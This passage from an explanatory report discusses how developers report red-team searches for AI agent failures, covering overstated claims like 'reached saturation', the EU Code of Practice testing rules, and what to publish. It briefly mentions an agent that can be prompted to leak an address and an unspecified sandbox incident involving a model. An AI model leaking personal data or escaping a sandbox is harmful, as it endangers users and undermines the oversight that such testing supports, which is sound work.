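| "Independent" | The teams shared instructions and a way of reaching the agent, so they could easily miss the same failures |
| "Comprehensively" | Nobody can check this word, whereas the details about sessions, language and copies show what another team should add |
| "Reached saturation" | The report doesn't define saturation, and the teams had seen nine of the 24 types only once |
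| "Covered 92.5% of its failures" | This is sample coverage, which counts common types more heavily. If the search could reach 34 types, the teams found 71% of them. Neither figure includes failures outside the search frame |
| "Rare and minor" | A type that is rare in the search may be common in use, and the log has no information about the harm from unseen types |
| No mention of the budget | Readers will assume that the teams stopped because they had reached saturation |

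An executive may not read three paragraphs, so the honest version can be shortened to: "The agent can fail in at least 24 ways. New kinds of failure were appearing more slowly when the money ran out, and nobody has tested several copies of the agent at once." This leaves out every estimate but doesn't suggest that the search was complete.

### What the rules require

The most detailed rules come from the European Union. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

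The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

A company that signs the Code compiles a list of risks, adds several that the Code specifies, and assesses each one before putting a model on the market. These assessments support a claim about the listed risks. The Code also calls for open-ended testing. METR (2025), in an outline of a safety framework keyed to the Code, describes the purpose of this testing as "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". The company therefore has to look beyond its list, but that requirement doesn't determine how long it should search or what it can conclude when it stops finding new problems.

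Other requirements concern the quality of the search. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarizes two of them. According to its *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must draw out a model's abilities using methods that are at least as good as the state of the art and that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. According to its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts.

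Signatories report their measures to the EU's AI Office, in detail proportionate to the risk. The European Commission explains in the Code that companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time they notice a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten. Whenever a company revises its safety framework, it must log what changed and why, which would also be good practice for codebooks.

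The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. A company that reports only that it followed the Code has therefore not shown that its search was adequate, let alone that few failures remain.

### How much to publish

The strongest reason to withhold details is that people could misuse them. If the company publishes the exact words that make the agent leak an address, other people can use them before the company fixes the fault. Even a precise list of untested areas could help an attacker. Published scenarios can also end up in training data.

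These dangers apply much more to attack recipes than to counts. Nobody can attack the agent just by knowing that nine failure types each appeared once. The company can publish the counts immediately, describe the gaps in general terms, and release transcripts after it has fixed the failures. Regulators and outside evaluators can see the rest under confidentiality rules, which the Code provides for.

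Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside because a company can use it to hide an embarrassing result as well as a valuable method. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review its card, the company said it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not substantiate. The model noted that the card did not separately describe two observations related to the sandbox incident. Anthropic explained that outside partners had made them, that it needed permission to describe them, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported.

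Readers can't check that judgment, but they at least know that something is missing and why. In their 2024 question bank, Feffer and colleagues similarly called for a justification of any detail withheld or delayed. Developers could avoid some of these gaps by agreeing with partners, before testing starts, on what they may publish.

Publishing estimates also risks false precision. Readers may remember a missing mass of 7.5% and forget that it assumes random draws. If a team chose every session by hunch, it may do better to leave the estimate out and say why. It should still publish the counts of singletons and doubletons so that readers can make their own calculations. Without any numbers, readers have only words like "extensive", which are even easier to misread.

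Full disclosure could also put careful teams at a disadvantage. A company that searches for a month will probably list more failure types than one that searches for a day, and customers may decide that the first company's agent is worse. Reporting search effort next to the number of failure types makes the comparison fairer. Regulators can help by not treating a long list as an admission of fault. The Code already takes this approach to reports of serious incidents.

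Outside reviewers can compare what companies choose to publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a center for AI security, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, without testing the models. A review like this can catch a missing session count or an undefined term, but only someone with access to the full log can check whether the nine singletons are real.
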